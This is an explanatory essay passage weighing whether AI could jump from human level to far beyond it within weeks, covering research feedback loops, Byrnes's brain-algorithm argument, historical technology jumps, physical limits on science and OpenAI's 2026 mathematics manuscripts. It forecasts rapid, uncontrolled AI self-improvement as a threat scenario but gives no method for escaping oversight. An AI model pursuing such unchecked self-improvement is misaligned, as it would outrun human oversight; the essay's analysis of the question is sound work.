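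Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback loop to get stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure from Cunningham and colleagues is an average since early 2025, so the most recent models could already be adding more per point.

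A loop that is too weak to cause a runaway today could become strong enough after full automation, because human review would no longer limit how much a better model adds to research. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues and by Naam are good evidence that a runaway has not already begun, but much weaker evidence about the loop in the strong scenario.

### Short bursts of acceleration

A loop can also pass the test for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI that can improve only one of two processes that training requires. Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Making the same process another 100 times as efficient would save less than half a unit.

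Other gains, such as those from fitting a program more closely to its chips, stop at a low limit. AI is also best at these improvements, because it can check its results quickly and with few resources. Company data from the early months of a loop could therefore show dramatic acceleration but be of little use in predicting how far the loop will go.

AI might also improve quickly at AI research and slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term. Progress would speed up in mathematics, coding and other fields where a computer can check the answer, while work that depends on judgement or scarce data would lag. The strong scenario requires AI that outperforms human scientists in general, so this acceleration wouldn't be enough.

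### Experiments that would narrow the range

More analysis of past trends is unlikely to settle whether r is above 1, because many causes changed at once. Whitfill and Ho propose experiments instead. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many useful improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well as the others, fixed compute would be a much weaker objection to the foom scenario.

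They would also test new methods at many scales to learn how often a result from a small training run holds in a large one. In another experiment, they would train old methods on new data and new methods on old data, to separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from better data. If most past progress came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely.

The most informative tests need as much compute as a leading model, so only a few companies could run them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. Companies could use AI in place of human researchers in the experiments, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but they would address the uncertainty about compute more directly than hiring and wage data can.

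### Days or months

Forecasts of the speed have become more cautious. Forethought notes that Yudkowsky allowed in 2013 for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and that Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible in 2014. Forethought's own results mostly concern timescales of months, and it gives only about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast behind AI 2027. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical still, and doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

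In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Forethought gives a chance of about 60% to a roughly equivalent speedup, three years of progress in one. But Forethought's estimate assumes full automation, while METR's participants also had to consider whether that would happen by 2029.

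A rise within days needs both a very high starting speed and very short rounds of improvement. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain helped with the next one immediately. With r above 1, it implies that software becomes infinitely good on a particular date, which nobody expects to happen. In practice, the AI has to find an improvement, test it and put it to use before it can help with the next. Forethought's essay on the dynamics of explosions calls the time this takes the generation time.

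If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, the essay shows, software's abilities can't reach infinity by any finite date, however much each round achieves. Reaching infinity would require the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so all the rounds together take four years. The essay considers it highly unlikely that real rounds could keep shrinking like this forever. Even with a minimum round time, growth could still be faster than exponential, so a foom remains possible.

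A foom depends on how many rounds of improvement fit into four weeks and how much each one achieves. With ten-day training runs, only two rounds would finish, and each would have to make software ten times as efficient. With one round a week, each would need a 3.2-fold gain. With one round a day, each would need only an 18% gain, but the company would have to find, test and start using an improvement that large every day for four weeks. Only improvements that need no retraining could arrive that fast, and the estimates of r rely on past rates of progress that came mostly from improvements that needed new models and long experiments.

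## Whether one new algorithm could make the jump without a loop

One large enough discovery could raise AI's ability as much as dozens of rounds of improvement. Premise (4′) is that a single new algorithm, which a person could find, takes AI from about human level to far beyond it on the same chips.

The company would still have to train a model with the new algorithm. If its training runs normally take 100 days, the algorithm would have to be about 360 times as efficient as the old one to produce a hundredfold gain in a four-week run. The nearest precedent is the transformer, which is estimated to be about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM, but developers achieved that gain over six years, as their training runs grew.

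### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, the physicist who broke down the falling cost of matching GPT-2, makes the most detailed case for premise (4′) in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers haven't found yet.

His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The genome is small, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very long. Yet with this one design people have invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

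Nobody has turned this algorithm into a program. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict each other and the simulations that support them are toy models. With a correct and complete theory, programmers could build something with all the abilities of a cortex.

Byrnes also believes that language models lack this core and will never acquire it, whatever training or tools companies add. His example of what they lack is the ability to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, as groups of people sometimes do. He doesn't argue for this belief in the essay, although much of the rest depends on it.

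Once someone finds the algorithm, he expects the remaining steps to be cheap and quick.

| | Byrnes's estimate | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute to train human-level AI | a thousandth of GPT-4's, or 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations | almost 10<sup>27</sup> for the largest run of 2026, as projected |
| Length of that training run | a couple of weeks | about 100 days |
| Further research to reach superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | millions of person-years in AI 2027's scenario |

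He counts the 0 to 30 person-years from when the new kind of AI first does something impressive that language models can't. He thinks so little work remains because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which quickly gives them human knowledge but makes it unclear how they could go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from experience, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Once such a program reaches the level of a skilled player, which takes a lot of work, it needs little more than extra training to get far above any human.

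Byrnes expects a sudden rise in intelligence without recursive self-improvement. He uses Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of the rise equals the effort put into improving intelligence divided by the difficulty of improving it. In the loop scenario, the difficulty is high and keeps rising, but AIs doing the research supply effort that rises even faster. In Byrnes's account, the difficulty drops once someone has the right algorithm, so a small team is enough. The AI might then start improving itself, but it would already be superhuman by then.

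He estimates that the new AI would take up to two years to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run doing it, perhaps within a week. Only the low end of that range is a foom in the strict sense. But he counts from a point well below human level, so the part of the rise that matters here could be much shorter than the whole.

### Whether a gaming chip would be enough

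Byrnes supports his low compute figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). He gives a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090, a gaming chip from NVIDIA, could run an AI of von Neumann's ability at human speed. The estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. The first version might need far more compute, and a jump within weeks depends on that version. He later replied to this objection that researchers would probably do most of the efficiency work before the AI impressed anyone.

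In his main method, Carlsmith allows for up to 10<sup>15</sup> signals across the brain's synapses each second and up to 100 operations to imitate each one. Byrnes thinks 10<sup>14</sup> signals and one operation are enough, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, close to the chip's 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. He thinks even this is too high, because a computer could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it needs thousands of times more work to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

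Training could also take little computation, for a similar reason. Raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the same ratio for language models might be several hundred million. If a brain-like AI had the brain's ratio, anyone who could run it could also train it. One gaming chip would still need about eight months for a training run of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations at its top speed, and more than seven years at the speed Byrnes uses. He expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips, which would take about three weeks.

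Memory is the weakest part of the estimate. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That is four times the gaming chip's memory, but Byrnes did not change his odds. He also reports Jacob Cannell's objection that training would take about 1,000 chips, because of memory rather than arithmetic. A commenter adds that fetching the strengths of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses fast enough would require 100 gaming chips for a single mind. Byrnes replies that most of the brain's synapses don't hold separate pieces of knowledge, so a program could do without them, but nobody can check this without the algorithm.

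For a company with a large data centre, the number of minds it can run matters more than whether training takes one chip or 1,000, which hardly matters. The 2026 data centre described earlier could run 1.1 million von Neumanns if each needed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, but only 11,000 if each needed 100 times as much hardware. Sharing memory between copies wouldn't help much if each copy kept learning, because their parameters would diverge.

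A more basic dispute is whether the cortex does anything that AI doesn't. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If he is right, the human brain is no longer evidence that a large secret remains undiscovered. Other commenters point to experiments in which the brain's language areas and language models respond similarly to text. Byrnes answers that two networks can show similar activity even when they learn by importantly different methods.

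The cortex may also depend on many separate innovations. One commenter suggests something like 20, because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. Researchers might find a few of them, get a mediocre AI, and spend years finding the rest. Byrnes replies that the mediocre AI would impress nobody, because language models could already do everything it did. That explains why outsiders might be surprised, but not why the last few innovations should arrive within weeks.

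### Whether weaker versions would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the best-known argument against sudden jumps. In the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, he argues that an extremely intelligent AI will be preceded by a slightly worse one that already changes the world almost as much. He therefore expects the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

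Yudkowsky replies that a forerunner with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the effect. Nobody made a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo used little new technology compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go. He also compares AI to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times it grows about 20,000-fold in 10,000 generations. However, a reactor runs on a feedback loop, so this example supports a jump through a loop more than a jump from a single discovery.

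Christiano thinks such cases are rare in technology. He points out that if general intelligence is very useful, developers will accept slow and expensive versions of it early on. Ryan, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, applies this to Byrnes's scenario. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a large cluster will train an inefficient version that can automate much of AI research.

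Ryan also estimates how much more compute an AI needs to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human. AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. From this and similar evidence, he estimates that Go requires 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects slower returns for AI in general, where by his figures the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

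The speed of the jump depends on how much computation it took to train the first human-level version. If it took Byrnes's 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the 2026 data centre could do 300 times that much training in 15 hours, and 40,000 times as much in about 12 weeks. If it already took the whole data centre three months, neither increase would be possible within weeks on the same chips. The company would first have to make the algorithm more efficient, which is the gradual process Ryan describes.

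Christiano's view also suggests that someone would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed, because it would be worth so much money. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His counterexamples to the argument include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, and he notes that a $1 million prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The suitcase is a poor comparison, because no one was spending billions of dollars a year to improve it. A better reply is that few people could afford to try until recently. One commenter estimates that an experiment using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030.

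### One insight or thousands of tools

Hanson doubts that intelligence has a core to discover. After reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he wrote that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that brains do these tasks with a large stock of well-honed parts. He argued that software able to innovate in every field would need thousands of good parts too, so there is no one place to improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a system's overall design make a huge difference over other reasonable designs. He compared believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and will involve iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

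Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that one mechanism can cover many fields. Natural selection shaped the brain for making handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the same brain can design nuclear power plants without having evolved a special part for it. By 2021 he also thought that AI had turned out to need even less complicated machinery than he had expected.

Language models partly support each side. Developers use one basic design for translation, programming and mathematics instead of building separate parts for each, which counts against Hanson. But the models learned these skills from text that millions of people wrote over centuries, so they still depend heavily on the accumulated content he emphasised. A new algorithm wouldn't have to recreate that content. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, spends a day reading and experimenting, and then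 understands it better than any expert. Hanson's objection is harder to answer for skills that nobody has written down, which the AI would have to learn through slow practice in the world.

### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, judged by the earlier trend. AI Impacts found another five that brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. These counts can't be used directly as a base rate because the group mostly chose cases that already looked sudden, as its *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains.

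A broader list gives a lower figure. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a discussion on LessWrong, starts from 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have made a big jump. If closer study confirmed a third of those jumps, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%. One participant thinks this may be too high, because people bring up technologies they already suspect made a big jump.

The 8% doesn't translate easily into a probability for premise (4′). It covers a technology's whole history, whereas this jump has to come when AI is at about human level. On the other hand, AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. A hundredfold gain in AI software equals only two years of progress at its current fast rate, and smaller jumps are presumably more common.

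AI's own history gives another rough estimate, though the evidence is very weak because it rests on a single event. Between 2012 and 2023, one new design in language modelling, the transformer, brought an improvement by a factor in the hundreds. If such discoveries arrive about once every 11 years, there is about a 17% chance of one in the two years that ordinary progress takes to produce a hundredfold gain. Faster research wouldn't change that chance much, because it would speed up both the discoveries and ordinary progress.

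### What recent language models do to the argument

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that people would probably find out quite soon whether language models could reach superintelligence. Since then language models have begun to complete software tasks that take people 16 hours or more, and have contributed new results in mathematics. But in a comment on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he still holds that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. He admits that he has trouble turning this into concrete predictions, which makes his view hard to disprove with any particular success.

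His evidence is an estimate of how much each kind of training contributes to the models' abilities. He estimates that even if half of the training compute goes into rewarding correct answers, this might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns, with imitation supplying the rest. A commenter objects that a small amount of information can matter enormously, since a whole learning method fits into a few hundred lines of code.

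Byrnes also doubts NVIDIA's finding that such training can produce solutions the original model never reached. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will almost never solve it, but if training raises that rate to 95%, the model will solve it in 36% of attempts. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new way of thinking, but it is a very large gain, made without a new algorithm, for a company that wants AI to finish long projects.

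Byrnes applies a demanding standard to mathematics as well. Experts could quickly understand a recent AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using ideas they already had. Byrnes contrasts this with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs, and with the 200 years mathematicians took to build modern number theory. But no single mathematician has built a field of that size, so an AI could fail this test and still be von Neumann-level.

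The strong scenario starts with AI at human level. If that AI is a language model, Byrnes was wrong about what language models lack, but a far more efficient algorithm could still exist. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a person learns using a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train such an AI. The AI might discover the better algorithm itself. Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as much as search engines and programming tools do, and he thinks the discovery would have much the same consequences whoever made it.

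Forethought's starting workforce could do 30 person-years of work in under 20 minutes if the work divided perfectly, so the time needed for experiments would limit progress. A tenth of the 2026 data centre could perform enough operations for almost 50 full training runs a day if each took 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. But if each run took as much compute as today's largest, the company couldn't finish even one in four weeks with all its chips.

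## Whether more thinking gives more science

A loop of improvements or a much better algorithm would give the company more and better thinking. Premise (7) is that this thinking quickly becomes science. Whether it does depends on what "intellectual work" means. It can mean the thinking itself, measured in researcher-years. It can mean correct results, such as proofs without mistakes and predictions that come true. Or it can mean useful discoveries, which change what people can do, as vaccines and transistors did.

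The strong scenario is easiest to satisfy if it only requires more thinking. By the highest counts, a company's chips could produce more thinking than the world's scientists without any software gain. But many of those thoughts may be worthless. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the first round of First Proof, a test of AI models on math problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt says the models together solved "maybe eight" of the problems, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

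Correct results are harder to produce than thoughts, because someone or something has to find the mistakes. Useful discoveries are the hardest, because people usually have to build something, test it and put it to use. An AI workforce might produce more thoughts than human scientists on its first day, more correct results within weeks, and more useful discoveries only after years.

### How much each field depends on the physical world

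Suppose a project takes one month of thinking and eleven months of laboratory work. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would take eleven months instead of twelve, which is about 9% faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with the laboratory as the slow step instead of the human reviewer. A million von Neumann-level AIs would finish no sooner than one unless they found a way to shorten the laboratory work.

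Fields differ greatly in how much of this work they need. The waiting times in the table are rough.

| Field | What a result needs besides thinking | Typical wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | a check of the proof | hours by computer, months or years by people |
| Software | test runs on computers | seconds to months |
| Theoretical physics | measurements that show which theory is right | often years |
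| Chemistry | making and testing substances | hours to months |
| Biology | growing cells, plants or animals | days to years |
| Medicine | trials on patients and official approval | years |

Theory ranks fairly high in the table because people can complete a theory without an experiment. Einstein reached general relativity mostly through mathematics and thought experiments. He finished it in 1915, but it could still have turned out to be wrong when astronomers first measured the bending of starlight it predicted, during an eclipse in 1919.

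In medicine, regulatory review alone can take longer than a foom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions the first American authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, even though it was an emergency and officials were trying to hurry.

### Getting by with fewer experiments

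Better thinking could also reduce the amount of laboratory work. If the eleven months consist of eleven month-long experiments, a better scientist might see that four would settle the question. With instant thinking, the project would then take four months and be three times as fast. If a simulation and old data each replaced one of the four experiments, the project would take two months and be six times as fast. But none of this helps if the eleven months are a single trial that follows patients for the whole period.

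MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could make all three savings on a large scale. When experiments are scarce and thinking is plentiful, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the best experiments and analysing the data. They think simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body.

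Their best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match its output from one year. However, AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, and laboratory methods show details that matter for designing drugs. It was also trained on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. In a field without such data, someone would have to take the measurements first.

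A company could also run many experiments at the same time. This would shorten projects whose experiments don't depend on each other, but cells would not grow any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct human laboratory workers at first and robots later. Building laboratories and training their staff would take much longer than four weeks.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, starting soon after AI matches human research. They use an equation like the one for software progress, but apply it to technology as a whole:

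(dA/dt)/A = constant × S<sup>0.75</sup>A<sup>−2.4</sup>

A is the level of technology and S is research effort. As before, the exponents allow for duplicated work and for discoveries getting harder to find. With these values, when research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year, which is roughly the historical pattern.

To make progress ten times as fast for a decade, research effort has to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year to keep up as research gets harder, a total increase of about 600-fold. In one conservative forecast, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

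A thousandfold of that growth comes from more computing power for running AI, which the foom scenario rules out, and the remaining 10,000-fold or so comes from better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that delays from experiments and equipment could raise the growth needed for a century of progress in a decade to about 10,000-fold, so software alone would only just meet it. They also accept that more research effort could take a few years to speed up technology.

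The result depends heavily on whether thinking can replace physical work. American spending figures suggest that about 30% of the cost of research goes on things other than labour, so MacAskill and Moorhouse give physical inputs a weight of 0.3. They also assume that ρ is 0, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking and laboratory work have to be done one after the other, as in the twelve-month project, ρ is −1 and there is a low ceiling on how much extra thinking can speed up research.

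The economist Phil Trammell suggested another possibility. A growing workforce might first do the tasks that many researchers can do in parallel, until almost all the remaining tasks have to be done in sequence. Progress would then rise only with the logarithm of research effort. The table applies each assumption to a sudden increase in thinking, before discoveries get harder.

| Total thinking, compared with today | No physical limits | Physical inputs fixed, ρ = 0 | Physical inputs fixed, ρ = −1 | Logarithmic |
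| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times (AI equals all human scientists) | 1.7 times as fast | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 360 times (Forethought, after a millionfold gain) | 83 | 22 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

When the machines do as much thinking as the world's scientists, technology as a whole speeds up by 40% to 70%. Four weeks would then bring six or seven weeks of ordinary progress. Even with 360 times as much thinking, four weeks would bring between ten weeks and six years of ordinary progress, depending on how progress is assumed to scale with effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear if the scaling is logarithmic, since ten million times the effort would then make progress only about 13 times as fast.

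They also point out that their claim is about average progress across fields. The world could see a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough, even if medicine and particle physics stood still and patients got no new drugs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

If premise (7) holds anywhere, it should hold in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 6 October, 39 days later, it published 722 manuscripts by the model, in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's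 premium chatbot.

One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had worked on for many years. If correct, the proof would show that for many practical problems even a roughly optimal solution is hard to compute.

About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is weak evidence of the true error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read them.

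Mathematicians disagree about the rest. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Harvard's Michael Douglas spoke of a new era for mathematics. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant, and that only one of the 30 had a Lean check.

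Computers can check a proof much faster than people. OpenAI's model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument two months later.

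Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to make sure that this is the statement everyone cares about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

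Translating a proof into Lean can also be slow. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof that cites a deep earlier result. That result was not yet in Lean's library, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. This obstacle should shrink as the library grows, and AI can do much of the work.

Understanding new results takes the longest. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, but that people appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she found the manuscript unclear and full of references to earlier work that it didn't discuss.

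If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean check. If each took a specialist a month to check, checking them all would take 18 years of work, or a month for 216 specialists. But a company that produced a thousand times as many results would need 216,000 specialists to check them in a month. Human checking would then limit how fast people could benefit from the results, though not necessarily how fast AI could build on them.

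An AI can use a theorem as soon as Lean has checked it, even if no person understands the proof. Mistakes in unchecked results can spread to later results, as the sign error did. If one in 50 unchecked results is wrong and a line of research relies on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is 36%. The company could avoid this by building only on checked results, but that would slow its progress.

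The episode is good evidence that, in mathematics, AI can turn thinking into correct results within weeks. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, because no program can certify that a drug works or that a material will last 20 years. It also shows that a correct result need not be useful. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a claimed method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in roughly *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps, where the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup>. AI models spend most of their computation on such multiplications, but the new method may not speed them up in practice. Earlier record-breaking methods of this kind have been slower than ordinary ones at every practical size, because their savings appear only for gigantic tables.

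### Whether AI could get the practice it needs

AI can learn mathematics from a huge written record and check its own attempts, but in most occupations it can do neither. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would therefore not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. An AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at the real work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

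Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people take. Training AI on these texts is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the written code is the work itself. The same is true of mathematical proofs, so OpenAI's results are only weak evidence against his argument.

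The usual answer is that AI will become more sample-efficient, so it will learn more from the same experience. Reed replies that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency is useless if the AI has no relevant experience to learn from. He doubts that simulations can supply that experience, because an AI that has never done a task can't tell whether its simulation is realistic. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test.

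He also makes a more speculative argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose when they see it. Until they choose, that information doesn't exist, so no amount of intelligence in a data centre could work it out. This argument is strong for business but much weaker for chemistry, where the facts exist regardless of what people choose.

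In September 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought answered arguments of this kind. He accepts that a trained model does badly outside its training, and that a model that has learned chess can't play Go. But he argues that the same learning method may work for both, as AlphaZero's did, and that human learning also works far outside the tasks it evolved for. A company could develop a learning method on one set of computer tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep improving it until it worked on all of them. The AI would only need to be able to learn a job as quickly as a person does, not know every job before leaving the data centre.

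Davidson's examples are all successes, and people tend to forget learning methods that worked on only one kind of problem. AlphaZero's games also had exact rules, which most jobs don't. Still, his argument is a good answer to the claim that AI would need a vast amount of practice in each job, though he accepts that it needs some real practice.

Davidson also thinks data shortages would slow the software explosion itself. Today's AI understands current methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them. No such pages will exist for a method AI has just invented, so AI may understand it poorly at first. Companies also improve their training data by paying human experts to write good examples, which won't help once AI is better than the experts. He expects these problems to make every step harder by a similar amount. If each step takes 50% longer, steps of 10, 8 and 6 days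 become steps of 15, 12 and 9 days, so progress still accelerates.

He would be surprised if the shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. A doubling would be a small correction to a one-year forecast, but it would turn a four-week foom into an eight-week one. He also thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

The job of an engineer in a chip factory is a good test of both views. She finds out why some chips fail and adjusts the machines that make them. Davidson estimates that 1,000 people wearing cameras and recording their screens could collect 300 years' worth of experience in any job within four months. If a person needs five years to become good at the engineer's job, and AI learns as efficiently as a person, the recordings would contain enough experience after two days.

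A leading chip takes roughly three months to pass through the factory. Two days of recordings would therefore show many adjustments and many finished chips, but almost never an adjustment together with its effect. Four months of recordings would include some adjustments along with their effects, but the AI would then have to try its own adjustments and wait another three months for each set of results.

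Reed considers a similar case in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, AI would need months of data to begin with, and the first attempt would fail. He expects delays like this to slow the rise of AI by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, says in the same article that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods to use directly.

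Davidson guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. For the engineer's job, four months of recording and two rounds of trials would take ten months, which fits his guess. With six rounds it would take 22 months, closer to Reed's view. The AI company would first need the factory's permission. Davidson expects AI companies to offer large sums, or to promise that an AI trained on a firm's data will work only for that firm. He also expects competition to force reluctant firms to agree, but a chipmaker with few serious rivals could refuse for longer than most.
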